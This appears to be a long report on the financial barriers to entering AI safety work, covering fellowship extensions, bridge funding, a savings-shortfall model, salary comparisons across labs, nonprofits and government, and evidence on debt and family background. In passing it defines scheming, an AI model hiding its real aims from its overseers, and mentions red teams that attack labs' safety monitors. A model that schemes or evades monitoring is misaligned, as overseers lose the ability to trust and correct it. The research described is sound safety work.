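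MATS now funds the extension itself and starts it about two weeks after the main programme, which removes most of that gap for the fellows who get it. MATS's figure of more than 80% counts only fellows who apply for an extension. According to its summer 2026 call, about 75% of all fellows continue, so roughly 30 people in a cohort of 120 would not, though some of them have jobs or degrees to go to. Pivotal offers extensions of up to six months and accepted about 90% of extension applicants in its last cohort.

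An extension delays the job search but gives people time to save for it. A fellow who puts aside $2,000 a month would save $12,000 over a six-month extension. Five months after a four-month MATS extension ended in July 2024, three of the 18 participants who replied to a MATS follow-up had no paid position of any kind, six were doing independent research and four were doing PhDs. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and then did so. Half of the 36 participants didn't reply, and three people are too few to give a reliable rate, but the results show that some people who have completed two programmes can still be without paid work five months later.

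Fellows at Anthropic have better prospects of a job with their host, but many leave without one. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, a June 2026 article on the technology careers site Built In, reported that 25% to 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts got a full-time offer. Anthropic says it guarantees no offers. Its fellows do have more to live on afterwards. After four months at $3,850 a week, someone who spent $4,000 a month would have about $51,000 left before tax.

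Some people take another fellowship. One researcher checked the profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine programmes and found that 139 (21.5%) had done more than one. Eighty had done another fellowship before the one in question and 72 had done one after it. About 20% of ERA's fellows went on to another, compared with 7% of MATS's. These figures are probably a little low, since current fellows have not had time to do another.

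The researcher doubted that this was efficient. A commenter replied that a fellowship combines mentorship with transition funding, and that some people will need six months where others need three. Both may be right, because the profiles don't show why anyone took a second place. Someone with no savings may have taken it because it was the next available income. A second place is a poor way to cover a gap in income, since the person has to compete again, wait for the start date and perhaps pay rent in another city.

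### Bridge funding

Bridge funding covers the gap between one programme or grant and the next job. Coefficient Giving will consider providing it, and its examples of people it might support include a management consultant who spends three months exploring options and applying for jobs.

Coefficient Giving takes six weeks to decide, so a fellow whose MATS programme ends on 10 April 2027 would need to apply by the end of February to hear back before it ends. That is only the sixth week of the programme, when they may have few results to report. BlueDot Impact decides faster, so the same fellow could apply there in late March with many more results.

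Bridge, the MATS Residency's track for researchers from neighbouring fields, also takes MATS alumni who temporarily can't join a frontier lab. At the end, residents get four to eight weeks of help with their next move. But the track isn't for people new to research. The wait for a place can also be long: the winter round closed on 31 October, with offers due in late December and the next round opening in March. Someone who missed the October deadline and ran out of money in January would need other support.

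### How much savings a person needs

The peak shortfall is the largest total by which a person's costs exceed their receipts at any point on the way in. It equals the savings or family help they need:

S = max over t of [C(t) − R(t)]

C(t) is the total the person has spent from the start up to time t, and R(t) is the total they have received. The maximum matters because money that arrives in month nine can't pay the rent in month five.

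Suppose two people each study full-time for six months, do a 12-week MATS fellowship that pays $19,200 in total, and then wait four months for a job. The table counts the fellowship as three months of costs, because rent is due three times, and ignores tax. One person lives with their parents and spends $800 a month. The other rents a home, has a child and spends $5,000 a month, including during the fellowship, even though the programme provides housing.

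| Point in time | Living with parents | Renting, with a child |
|---|---|---|
| After six months of study | $4,800 short | $30,000 short |
| After the fellowship | $12,000 ahead | $25,800 short |
| After four months of waiting | $8,800 ahead | $45,800 short |
| Peak shortfall | $4,800 | $45,800 |

The renter spends about six times as much a month but needs more than nine times the savings. If monthly costs are c, the fellowship leaves a surplus of $19,200 − 3c, which covers the four-month wait as long as c is no more than about $2,740. Someone with costs below that level needs savings of 6c to get through the study period, so each extra $100 a month adds $600. Someone with costs above it needs 13c − $19,200 to last until the end of the wait, so each extra $100 a month adds $1,300.

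A 20% tax on the stipend would add $3,840 to the savings the renter needs, while the person living with their parents would still need $4,800. A delay in the first payment affects both people during the fellowship, but it raises the maximum savings needed only for the person living with their parents. They would need $5,600 if the money arrived a month after the start.

The example also assumes that both people get a place on the first attempt, which is optimistic given the odds. With three cohorts a year, missing one round adds about four months of costs. The person at home would then need $8,000 and the renter $65,800, a sum few people have to spend on a career change.

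### How a grant at the start changes the sum

How much a grant helps depends on when it arrives. The next table compares a $20,000 grant at the beginning, the same grant after the fellowship, and keeping a job while studying in the evenings until the fellowship starts.

| Support | Peak shortfall, living with parents | Peak shortfall, renting with a child |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,800 | $45,800 |
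| $20,000 at the start | $0 | $25,800 |
| $20,000 after the fellowship | $4,800 | $30,000 |
| Evening study while employed | $0 | $15,800 |

A grant paid after the fellowship comes too late to help the person living at home, who has to find $4,800 before then. A quarter of the $20,000 would be enough if it were paid at the start. The average BlueDot Impact Rapid Grant, a little over $3,000, would cover nearly four of that person's six months but less than three weeks of the renter's. Small early grants are therefore a cheap way to help young people with low costs, but they do little for parents.

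Keeping the job during a longer period of evening study reduces the peak savings the renter needs by more than the $20,000 grant does. A $30,000 grant at the start would reduce the peak by the same amount as keeping the job, leaving the renter to find $15,800 for the wait at the end. With either option, the renter would still need bridge funding, because the last four months cost $20,000 regardless. If the new job begins the week after the fellowship, the renter needs no savings in either case.

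### What a career break costs

The peak shortfall is the cash a person needs to get through the break. It can be very different from the break's opportunity cost, which excludes rent and food because the person would have paid for them anyway.

An engineer who earns $10,000 a month and leaves for the 13 months in the example gives up $130,000 and receives $19,200, a loss of $110,800 before tax. If the employer had been paying 5% of salary into a pension, the engineer also loses $6,500 and the growth on it. Lost seniority could reduce later pay too. If the engineer returns to industry and earns $500 a month less than they otherwise would have for five years, they lose a further $30,000, which brings the total to about $147,000.

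If this engineer lives with their parents on $800 a month, they need only $4,800 to cover their living costs. Someone who earns $4,000 a month loses $32,800 in wages over the same period, less than a third of the engineer's loss, but may be unable to cover their living costs if they pay rent and support a child.

Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* aims to prevent lost wages by matching a participant's current salary, up to a cap, for six months to two years while they develop a plan for a new project. For people between jobs, it uses a benchmark instead. It offers up to two years partly to give people a more stable income. The first cohort is for people with strong backgrounds in security, so it doesn't help beginners, and the programme doesn't guarantee participants funding or a job at the end.

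People who take a break may also fail to get back into a comparable job. One EA Forum commenter complained that the effective altruism movement does a terrible job of telling people how hard it is to find work in AI safety, and wanted programmes to publish how many applicants they accept. Another thought that hiring could improve quickly and that the downside for many people was low, since industry would still value the machine-learning skills they had learned. A third predicted that organisations would grow slowly and painfully, however much money they had.

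The commenter who made the point about skills also thought that people should be slower to recommend AI safety to anyone at risk of hardship, and that career guides tend to be written as if readers can spend months unemployed. Skills that keep their value protect someone's earnings over the following years but don't pay the rent while they look for a job. Someone with $5,000 in the bank could be right that they will find work in industry within six months and still lose their home before then. The commenter thought the protection from skills was much weaker, if it existed at all, for people who had spent the time on policy, strategy or community building.

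No one in the discussion had data on how long people take to get back into industry, but one account suggests that the search within AI safety can be long. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes a full-time move into the field that began in March 2025, with about seven months spent mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. It advises people who keep getting rejected to choose a problem and start working on it, but only if they have a sufficient financial safety net. This excludes many of the people who could least afford seven months of applications.

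Pivotal tells applicants that a 3% acceptance rate sounds intimidating but shouldn't determine whether they apply. This is good advice for people who can keep their jobs until they have an offer, since an application takes a few hours and someone with relevant experience probably has better odds than 3%. It would be bad advice for people deciding whether to resign first to study, because they would risk months of wages.

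## Pay in nonprofits, universities, government and frontier labs

Someone who has lived on savings for a year before finding a job has to rebuild them, and how quickly they can do so depends on their employer. Pay for fairly similar research ranges from about $50,000 a year at a university to $350,000 or more at a frontier lab, excluding shares. This gap raises the opportunity cost of every year spent outside the labs and affects which lower-paid jobs people with debts or children can afford to keep.

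### Base salaries in the Bay Area

Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) offered $350,000 to $500,000 in San Francisco. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* offers $295,000 to $500,000, and its *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* offers $250,000 to $445,000. Google DeepMind's base pay is much lower. Its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) offered $174,000 to $253,000 to engineers with at least three years' experience.

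Pay varies even more among nonprofits. FAR.AI's *Research Engineer* lists $100,000 to $190,000, depending on experience and location. METR (2026) pays $285,548 to $503,116 and may pay exceptional researchers much more. Transluce's *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* lists $250,000 to $500,000. Redwood Research offers $350,000 to $850,000, according to 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research*.

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. It was a nonprofit until January, when it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose that can take investors' money (Apollo Research, 2026). It offers $214,000 to $280,000 for a security research job in San Francisco that requires five years' security experience (Apollo Research, *AI Security Researcher*).

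For universities, the table uses a rough estimate of average American postdoc pay from Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026). Bay Area universities probably pay more, and PhD students usually earn less than postdocs.

| Employer | Kind | Base salary | Shares or bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average US postdoc (Epoch AI) | University | About $50,000 | None |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | $100,000–$190,000 | None |
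| Google DeepMind | Frontier lab | $174,000–$253,000 | Shares, 15% target bonus |
| Apollo Research | Company | $214,000–$280,000 | Shares |
| OpenAI, oversight | Frontier lab | $250,000–$445,000 | Shares |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | $250,000–$500,000 | None |
| METR | Nonprofit | $285,548–$503,116 | None |
| OpenAI, alignment | Frontier lab | $295,000–$500,000 | Shares, possible bonus |
| Anthropic | Frontier lab | $350,000–$500,000 | Shares |
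| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | $350,000–$850,000 | None |

Base pay can be higher at nonprofits than at labs. METR's minimum is over $110,000 higher than Google DeepMind's. Redwood also pays well for support work, offering $250,000 to $300,000 for an IT administrator job open to people with one to four years' experience.

Few newcomers will earn these salaries, though. METR's minimum of $285,548 is also the minimum for its infrastructure engineer, a job that requires eight years' experience, so it probably isn't what METR would expect to pay a beginner. Redwood has at most ten employees, and 80,000 Hours' job board lists five open roles there. FAR.AI, by contrast, recommends its job to software engineers who are changing fields. Its salary range is close to what the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, offered in 2024. The center's *Research Engineer* lists $100,000 to $140,000 for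 junior engineers and $140,000 to $180,000 for mid-level ones.

The nonprofits that match the labs' pay seem to hire people the labs would also want. Someone who has just finished a fellowship is more likely to get an offer from an employer like FAR.AI, at a salary that is high for a charity but perhaps a third of what Anthropic pays.

### Government and lab pay in London

The UK AI Security Institute's *Control Red Team* lists a salary of £65,000 to £75,000 at Level 3, the lowest level for that job, and £145,000 at Level 7, the highest. Much of this is a "technical allowance" on top of civil service base pay, which is £39,850 at Level 3. AI Security Institute's *Careers* explains that staff receive the allowance with the rest of their salary and can spend it as they like. But the Institute's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to base pay.

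| Employer in London | Salary | Pension contribution or shares |
|---|---|---|
| The Alan Turing Institute, two-year post | £45,505–£51,465 | Unstated |
| AI Security Institute, Level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | Pension, about £11,500 |
| AI Security Institute, Level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | Pension, about £13,700 |
| AI Security Institute, Level 7 | £145,000 | Pension, about £21,600 |
| Apollo Research | £144,000–£189,000 | Shares |
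| Anthropic | £260,000–£370,000 | Shares |

The Anthropic figures are for a mid-level job, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. The Alan Turing Institute is a public research institute for AI and data science. Its post may not be a research job, so the comparison is loose.

Even the Institute's top salary is only 56% of Anthropic's minimum in the same city, although the two employers work on the same problems. The Institute's control red team attacks the monitors that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to catch dangerous behaviour by their AI systems, and Anthropic's London team hires people to develop control methods. A researcher who moved from the first team to the second could triple their salary without changing subject. If enough researchers did so, governments would find it harder to check the labs' work.

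Moving from San Francisco to London doesn't necessarily mean a pay cut. Apollo Research's 2025 job advertisement, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, converted pounds at about $1.35. At that rate, Anthropic's London range is worth $351,000 to $499,500, almost exactly what it pays in San Francisco. Apollo's London pay is about 9% below its San Francisco pay.

### Shares and the highest-paid researchers

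Nonprofits have no shares to give, while shares at the labs can be worth more than the salary. Epoch AI estimates that most frontier lab researchers are paid around $1 million a year, based on reported pay for mid-level OpenAI staff. The salary for OpenAI's alignment job is at most $500,000, so at least half of a $1 million package would have to come from shares and bonuses. A new recruit's package would probably be smaller.

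Shares do little to help new employees pay rent at first. Employees normally receive them in instalments over several years, and at an unlisted company they may have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. Google's shares trade publicly, which partly makes up for Google DeepMind's lower base salary. A newcomer with debts would do well to compare base salaries first and treat shares as a bonus of uncertain size. Over several years, though, ignoring shares would understate how much pay people give up by staying outside the labs.

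Epoch AI estimates that a few superstar researchers earn over $30 million a year, roughly 600 times a postdoc's pay. These figures cover only a handful of people, so newcomers can infer very little from them about their own prospects. According to Epoch AI, small differences in ability can produce huge differences in pay when one person's work reaches an enormous market and hiring more people can't make up for lower quality. Suppose a lab has the computing power for ten large experiments at a time. The best researcher learns something from three of them, and a very good one learns from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all learn from the same two.

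If this is right, a large pay gap is weak evidence that lab researchers are much better than researchers elsewhere. It would also mean that nonprofits can't expect donors to match the highest offers, because a charity, unlike a lab, can't spread a small improvement over hundreds of millions of customers.

### The same gap with rent, loans and a child

Suppose a researcher in the Bay Area has two offers, one from a nonprofit at $130,000 and one from a lab at $350,000. The lower salary is a third of the way up FAR.AI's range, and the higher one is the bottom of Anthropic's. A single person in California would pay roughly 30% of the lower salary in taxes and 39% of the higher one. The researcher also owes $90,000 in student loans at 6% interest over ten years, which costs $1,000 a month.

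The table compares a single renter in a one-bedroom flat at $2,500 a month with a single parent who pays $3,500 for a larger flat and $2,000 for childcare. All the costs are illustrative.

| Per year | Single, nonprofit | Single, lab | Parent, nonprofit | Parent, lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tax | $91,000 | $213,500 | $91,000 | $213,500 |
| Rent | $30,000 | $30,000 | $42,000 | $42,000 |
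| Loan repayments | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Childcare | $0 | $0 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Food, transport and everything else | $23,000 | $23,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Left over | $26,000 | $148,500 | –$17,000 | $105,500 |

The lab pays $122,500 a year more after tax than the nonprofit, about four years' rent on the single renter's flat. The renter can turn down the lab job and still save $26,000 a year, but the parent can't, because the nonprofit salary would put them another $17,000 in debt every year. Tax breaks for parents would reduce that shortfall by several thousand dollars but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

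A rise of about $30,000 would let the parent break even, at a salary of about $160,000. That is within FAR.AI's range, so an employer could keep them without matching the lab. They would have no shortfall at METR, where the minimum salary is only about $9,500 below that of OpenAI's alignment job, a difference of around $5,000 after tax. If the lab offer came from Google DeepMind at its $174,000 minimum, the parent would have only about $8,000 left over before any bonus or shares.

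Loans are a smaller burden in some cases than in this example. English graduates repay 9% of their income above a threshold, so their repayments fall if they take a lower salary. With a threshold of £29,000, someone earning £70,000 at the AI Security Institute would repay about £3,700 a year. In the United States, the government forgives the remaining federal student debt of people who make ten years of qualifying payments while working full-time for a government or a charity. This helps people with large debts and small, income-based repayments, but not the researcher in the example, who would have repaid everything by then.

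### Who can treat low pay as a choice

If the single renter's family had paid for their degree and bought them a flat, the renter would save about $68,000 a year on the nonprofit salary, and could see the extra lab pay as money they chose to give up for the work. The parent might care just as much about the work but have to refuse the same job. An employer could easily conclude that the parent was less committed, when the difference was wealth.

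The problem is worse in universities, where even the single renter would run short. A $50,000 postdoc salary is about $40,500 after tax, and the renter's costs are $65,000. They would have to share a flat, postpone loan repayments or get help from family. The parent would be $67,500 short.

A PhD prolongs the low pay. A student who receives $40,000 a year for five years gives up $450,000 before tax compared with the $130,000 job, and $1.55 million compared with the $350,000 one, though only someone who could already get the lab job loses the larger sum. A PhD can lead to higher pay later, since OpenAI looks for alignment researchers with a PhD or equivalent research experience. But the student has to live on the stipend until then, and five years is a long time to postpone having children or to pay a parent's bills on that income.

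### Taking a lab job first

The pay gap may not be a loss for AI safety if people at the labs do safety work. Anthropic's alignment researchers build misaligned models to study how failures arise, and Google DeepMind's team works on controlling its own AI agents. Such jobs offer people without savings a full salary from the start, with no grants to renew. Anthropic doesn't require formal credentials beyond a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. OpenAI helps eligible recruits with relocation, which would cover some of the moving costs that fellows often pay themselves.

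But this route is mostly open to people who already have relevant experience. Anthropic asks for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, and Google DeepMind asks for three years of it. A software engineer can get that experience in a paid job, while a nurse or a philosophy graduate would first need months of unpaid study.

People also disagree about how far lab work can replace work done elsewhere. Researchers inside a lab can study its newest models and change how it trains them. METR and the AI Security Institute can tell the public or the government what a lab has got wrong, which the lab's own employees are much less free to do. If both kinds of work are necessary, losing evaluators to the labs is a loss for safety even when they keep working on it.

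A lab job can also pay for lower-paid work afterwards. Let L be yearly pay at the lab after tax, P yearly pay in the later job after tax, and c yearly living costs. If c is greater than P, the savings from one year at the lab cover the shortfall for this many years:

(L − c) / (c − P)

The next table applies this to the two researchers above, leaving out shares and interest.

| Work after one year at the lab | Single renter | Parent |
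|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit job at $130,000 | No shortfall | 6 years |
| Postdoc at $50,000 | 6 years | 1.6 years |
| Independent research with no income | 2.3 years | 1 year |

These are long periods, and the parent's childcare costs would probably go down during the six years. Alternatively, the single renter could pay off the loan with the first year's savings. Lab experience is also evidence of ability, which a newcomer would otherwise have to produce through unpaid work. For people who can get the job, a year or two at a lab probably does more to solve their money problem than any grant described so far.

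The plan depends on keeping the same living costs and actually leaving. Someone who buys a house on a lab salary raises their living costs, c, and the lower-paid job may no longer cover the mortgage. Leaving also usually means giving up unvested shares, which become worth more as the company grows. Years at the lab also delay the work the person wanted to do, which matters a lot to anyone who thinks the next few years will decide how AI turns out.

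Lab employees can also fund other people's work without leaving their jobs. Anthropic offers to match some donations of employees' shares, and OpenAI may match charitable donations too. Part of the labs' high pay can therefore reach nonprofits, though the nonprofits then depend on donors with a stake in companies that the nonprofits may criticise.

### Competition between nonprofits and labs

Some nonprofits are trying to close the gap. In 2024, METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. Its current range for technical staff is 81% higher at the bottom and 38% higher at the top, though the jobs may differ somewhat. On its *Careers* page, METR now describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and it matches retirement contributions up to 8% of salary. Apollo Research has said it will raise salaries meaningfully soon. It said it became a company because demand for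 its research was growing, but the change also lets it offer shares.

The labs have raised their pay too. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* listed a salary of $315,000 to $340,000 in San Francisco. By June the bottom of the range had risen by 11% and the top by 47%. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* had listed £250,000 to £270,000, and the top has since risen by 37%. If a nonprofit kept its salaries level, the gap between its pay for experienced researchers and the labs' pay would have widened considerably within six months.

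Nonprofits have one advantage in hiring foreigners. Companies normally have to enter a lottery to sponsor someone for an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, but METR can skip the lottery because it is a nonprofit.

These pay rises suggest that METR sees the labs as rivals for the same people. Oliver Habryka had the same worry in 2023, when he defended the Long-Term Future Fund's 70% rule in the report by Bergal and colleagues. But salaries don't show how many people have left universities or nonprofits for labs, or whether money was the reason. Researchers could find out how many left by tracing former staff of METR, FAR.AI and university groups through the kind of profiles that one researcher used to trace 647 fellows. To find out why people left, the researchers would have to ask them about their debts, their dependants and the salary that would have kept them.

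## Who is kept out, on the evidence available

Nobody seems to have published figures on the family background, savings or debts of people who work in AI safety, or of people who tried to enter and gave up. Programmes know a fair amount about their applicants' degrees and research records, but not whether the applicants' parents could have paid six months' rent. Most of the evidence on who stays out therefore comes from a neighbouring community, other professions and studies of student debt.

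### What surveys have measured

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. They recruited almost all of them through a LessWrong post and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Most respondents were under 30, and roughly 40% had spent at least two years in the field. The main findings cover gender, politics, personality and opinions about research, but not money. A question about savings would have had limited value, because someone who had run out of money and left the field was unlikely to see the post. MATS's alumni survey had the same weakness.

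*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* covers some older surveys in which people did mention funding. When AI Safety Support surveyed people interested in the field in early 2021, industry professionals were more concerned about funding than academics were. The analyst found this surprising, but academics often have a salary or PhD stipend that lets them do some relevant research, whereas people in industry would have had to replace a wage. In another survey, only two of 61 people who had taken an introductory course planned to look for funding next, while most wanted a job, an internship or a fellowship. Perhaps few needed a grant, or few thought they could get one.

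The closest thing to a direct measurement is the *EA Survey 2020* by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, which collected 2,166 valid responses from people in the effective altruism movement. In the survey, 17.2% of respondents said they were in the first generation of their family to attend university. The share was 11.5% among respondents living in the United States, while 33% of American students in 2011–12 had parents who had not attended college.

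The American gap is large enough to suggest that effective altruism draws heavily on educated families. The comparison is rough, though, because some respondents living in the United States had studied elsewhere, and the national figure has probably fallen since 2012. Effective altruists also work on global poverty and animal welfare, and many AI safety researchers have no connection with the movement.

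The share was higher among respondents living in Britain, at 20.5%, but this doesn't mean they grew up poorer. Universities expanded at different times in different countries, so parents without degrees are more common in some places than others, even among comfortable families.

Rethink Priorities also asked respondents how often money or insecure work had been a major worry for them or their families during their childhood. Only a small minority answered "often" or "always". No one had asked the general public the same question, so there is nothing to compare the answers with. The answers also depend on both how much a family tended to worry and how much money it had.

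### Age, university and country as clues

People under 30 are less likely to have children or a mortgage and so need less in savings, which means a field that excluded people through cost would probably end up young. A new field that recruited through student groups would end up young too. The median respondent to the 2020 survey had joined the movement at 24. The least engaged respondents were considerably older than the rest, and Rethink Priorities speculated that older people might be more likely to drop out. None of this shows whether older people left because of money.

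The universities people attended are a better clue to family background, though only for groups. About 15% of Harvard's students are the first in their family to go to university, so a field that recruited at random from Harvard, and cost nothing to join, would have about the same share, not much above the 11.5% in the survey. Most respondents didn't go to Harvard, so a fair benchmark would lie somewhere between 15% and 33%. But much of the skew could come from university admissions, before anyone considers an unpaid research project.

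A degree is a much weaker guide to an individual's family wealth than to a group's. A student on a full scholarship and a banker's son can leave Oxford with the same degree, but only the banker's son can ask his family for help with rent.

A fellow's country is mostly a guide to living costs and visa requirements. A fellow from Bangalore may come from one of the city's richest families or may have borrowed the air fare. Counting nationalities would therefore show whether visa rules keep people out, but not whether those who get through are well off by the standards of their own country.

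### Economists and professors

Researchers have measured family background much more thoroughly in academia. *The Economics Profession's Socioeconomic Diversity Problem* (Stansbury and Schultz, 2023) used an annual survey of everyone who earns a research doctorate in the United States, which more than 90% of new PhDs answer. It compared economists with people in other fields by their parents' education, because the survey doesn't record family income. The table's figures come from the working paper, *Socioeconomic Diversity of Economics PhDs* (Schultz and Stansbury, 2022), and cover people born in the United States. The degree figures are for 2010–18.

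| Group | No parent with a bachelor's degree | A parent with a graduate degree |
|---|---|---|
| General population of similar age | 66% | 13% |
| People with a bachelor's degree | 44% | 29% |
| People with a PhD in any field | 26% | 50% |
| People with an economics PhD | 14% | 65% |
| People with an economics PhD from a top-15 programme | 6% | 78% |

The difference grows at every step. To compare two groups' chances of passing a step, divide each group's share after the step by its share before it, and then divide one result by the other. For a bachelor's degree, that gives

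(29 / 13) / (44 / 66) ≈ 3.3

A person with a graduate-educated parent was about 3.3 times as likely to earn a bachelor's degree as someone whose parents had no degree. Among people with bachelor's degrees, those with a graduate-educated parent were about 2.9 times as likely to go on to a PhD, and about seven times as likely to get one in economics. These ratios are approximate because the PhD holders earned their bachelor's degrees some years before the graduates they are compared with.

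Economics is the least diverse of the major PhD fields on this measure, followed by mathematics and computer science. Much of technical AI safety recruits from the latter two. Even if entering AI safety cost nothing, its researchers would probably come from more educated families than other graduates do.

Low pay doesn't seem to explain the economists' case well. Economics PhD students usually receive stipends, and economists are well paid by academic standards. Schultz and Stansbury found that part of the gap came from economists' undergraduate subjects and universities. Only 22% of economics graduates in 2016 had no parent with a degree, compared with 42% of all graduates, and economics PhDs were more than twice as likely as other PhDs to have attended one of a dozen or so elite universities. A substantial gap remained after they allowed for these factors, and they could say only that something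 specific to economics at graduate level might explain it.

They also warn against treating race as a substitute for class. Most first-generation PhDs don't belong to an underrepresented minority, and most minority PhDs aren't first-generation graduates. A fellowship that records only its fellows' ethnicity would learn little about how many had family money.

Morgan, LaBerge and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty*, surveyed professors in eight subjects at American universities that award PhDs. Of the 7,204 who described their parents' education, 22.2% had a parent with a PhD. About 0.9% of American adults held a PhD around the time the professors were born, so professors were up to 25 times as likely as other people to have a parent with one. Most people have two parents, so the share with a PhD parent could be twice 0.9%, which would lower the ratio to about 12.

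For AI safety, the more useful comparison is between professors and other people with PhDs. Only 11.8% of PhD recipients had a parent with a PhD, and the share was nearly twice as high among professors. The period between finishing a PhD and getting a permanent academic job resembles the one between a first fellowship and a salaried job in AI safety, since people in both work on short contracts for low pay while they apply for scarce posts. Morgan and colleagues suggest that family background may affect whether people can afford to stay in academia while they search. They didn't test this, and they also point to other advantages, such as having parents who understand academic hiring.

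They did find some signs that support from parents matters apart from income. Professors with a PhD parent rated their parents' support for their academic careers at 4.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.9 for other professors. Professors had also grown up in postcodes where the median income was about 24% higher than the national median, a far smaller difference than the one in parents' education. But a postcode contains rich and poor families, so this figure probably understates the income difference between the families themselves.

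Only 15.4% of the professors contacted for the survey gave their parents' education, and the list didn't include people who had already left academia. If people from poorer families leave more often, the survey can show that fewer of them remain, but not when or why the others left.

AI safety may be more open than academia in some respects. A strong software engineer can get a job without a PhD, and entering the field can take a year instead of ten. But a PhD student normally has a stipend for several years, whereas a newcomer to AI safety may have no income for the first six months. The academic figures can't show which of these differences matters more.

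### How debt changes career choices

Studies of parents' education compare people who differ in many ways. Two studies of student debt come closer to isolating the effect of money, because the debt varied for reasons that had little to do with the students.

Field (2009), in *Educational debt burden and career choice*, studied an experiment in which New York University's law school used a lottery to assign admitted students one of two aid packages. The packages were worth the same amount and were meant to help people go into public interest law, such as legal work for the poor.

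| | Loan package | Tuition package |
|---|---|---|
| While studying | Student owes a loan | School covers tuition |
| After taking a public interest job | School pays off the loan | Student owes nothing |
| After taking another kind of job | Student repays the loan | Student reimburses the school |

Students with the tuition package took public interest jobs at a rate more than a third higher than students with the loan, even though the two packages were financially equivalent. If tuition were $90,000, for example, a graduate with either package would pay nothing after going into public interest law and $90,000 after joining a corporate firm, so someone who considered only the money would make the same choice with both. When students learned the lottery result before enrolling, those who had won the tuition package were also about twice as likely to enrol.

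Field attributes the difference to a psychological response to debt. If newcomers to AI safety feel the same way, a calculation of the savings they need will understate how many drop out, because some would refuse to borrow even if they expected to be able to repay. Someone with good job prospects may well decide against borrowing $5,000 from a relative for six months of study.

The experiment is a poor guide to the size of any such effect in AI safety. The students had places at a leading law school and were choosing between salaried jobs. Newcomers to AI safety may have no salary, and they rarely have a funder who promises to pay off their loans. In countries where degrees are cheap, many will have no student debt.

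In *Constrained After College*, Rothstein and Rouse studied a highly selective American university that replaced the loans in its financial aid packages with grants in the early 2000s, which let them estimate how debt affected the jobs students took. They found that debt led graduates to choose substantially higher-paid jobs and made them less likely to take low-paid public interest ones.

This result conflicts with the standard economic model of how people plan their lives, in which people can borrow against their future earnings, so a debt only makes them slightly poorer over a lifetime. A graduate who expects to earn $2.5 million over a career and owes $25,000 has lost 1% of it. That loss should rarely change the mind of someone already willing to give up $30,000 a year to work for a charity. A large effect suggests that graduates can't borrow freely, or that they strongly dislike being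 in debt. Newcomers to AI safety are in a similar position, as a bank is unlikely to lend someone a year's rent because they hope to get a fellowship.

Student loan payments increase the savings a person needs. In the earlier example of peak shortfalls, the person living with parents needed $4,800 and the renter with a child needed $45,800. If each also paid $1,000 a month on a student loan, they would need $10,800 and $58,800. The loan more than doubles the savings needed by the person living with parents, who would otherwise have been well placed to make the move. American federal loans often allow lower payments when income falls, so the real increase may be smaller.

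The study by Rothstein and Rouse is fairly relevant to the later choice between employers, because its students attended a highly selective university and, like many AI safety candidates, had well-paid alternatives. But the highest-paid alternative to a university or nonprofit job in AI safety may itself be a safety job at a frontier lab. Debt might then move researchers from nonprofits to labs without reducing the number of people in the field. In the early 2000s, by contrast, each graduate who left public interest work for a bank reduced the number of people doing that work.

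*Paying for Law School*, an article based on a survey of law students, also offers evidence that loan debt affects career choice. It partly covers students' intentions, including whether they plan to use US loan forgiveness for public service. Intentions are weaker evidence than the jobs students take, so the article adds less than the lottery or the change in the university's aid policy.

### Networks, credentials and vocabulary

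People with money often have other advantages, some of which would still matter if every stage of the route paid a salary. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and with seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in fields such as law, government and technology. They were probably better off than most newcomers, but many still struggled to get in.

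Five people on the hiring side described interview questions that were meant to test candidates' values but in practice tested whether they knew the community. The questions concerned the events candidates had attended, the programmes they had completed and how fluently they used the field's vocabulary. Three organisations had trouble judging credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know which signals employers were looking for. One candidate had tried describing the same experience in different ways, depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about alignment or competence.

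People with experience in other fields can also face barriers that a higher stipend would not remove. In a comment on the interviews, someone with more than 20 years in public health wrote that several people had told them former government employees were too rigid for AI work. Four interviewees described another problem, which is that applicants may not recognise a job because its title means something else in their industry.

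Not knowing what help is available can look like a lack of money. A former organiser of AI Safety Support's 2021 survey recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents had wanted help that already existed. The range is wide because it came from memory, but even the lower figure means that a fifth of respondents needed information rather than new funding. The number of programmes has grown since then, which gives newcomers more options but also makes them harder to keep track of.

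Confidence is harder to measure. Professors' ratings of their parents' support (4.5 and 3.9) suggest that some people grow up with more encouragement to try for an academic career. An applicant who knows no researchers may be more likely to see a rejection as proof that they aren't good enough than one whose mother has supervised PhD students and who may see it as routine. With acceptance rates of around 5%, willingness to apply again could matter a lot. No one has tested this among fellowship applicants.

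Money can buy some of these advantages. Someone who can pay for a flight to San Francisco meets employers and picks up the vocabulary, and someone who can study unpaid for six months finishes a project that serves as a credential. Comparing richer and poorer applicants with the same contacts and publications would therefore miss the part of money's effect that comes through contacts and publications. Morgan and colleagues faced a similar problem when they studied which universities employ professors with educated parents. They adjusted for the prestige of the university where each professor earned a PhD, but recognised that parents' education probably affects that too.

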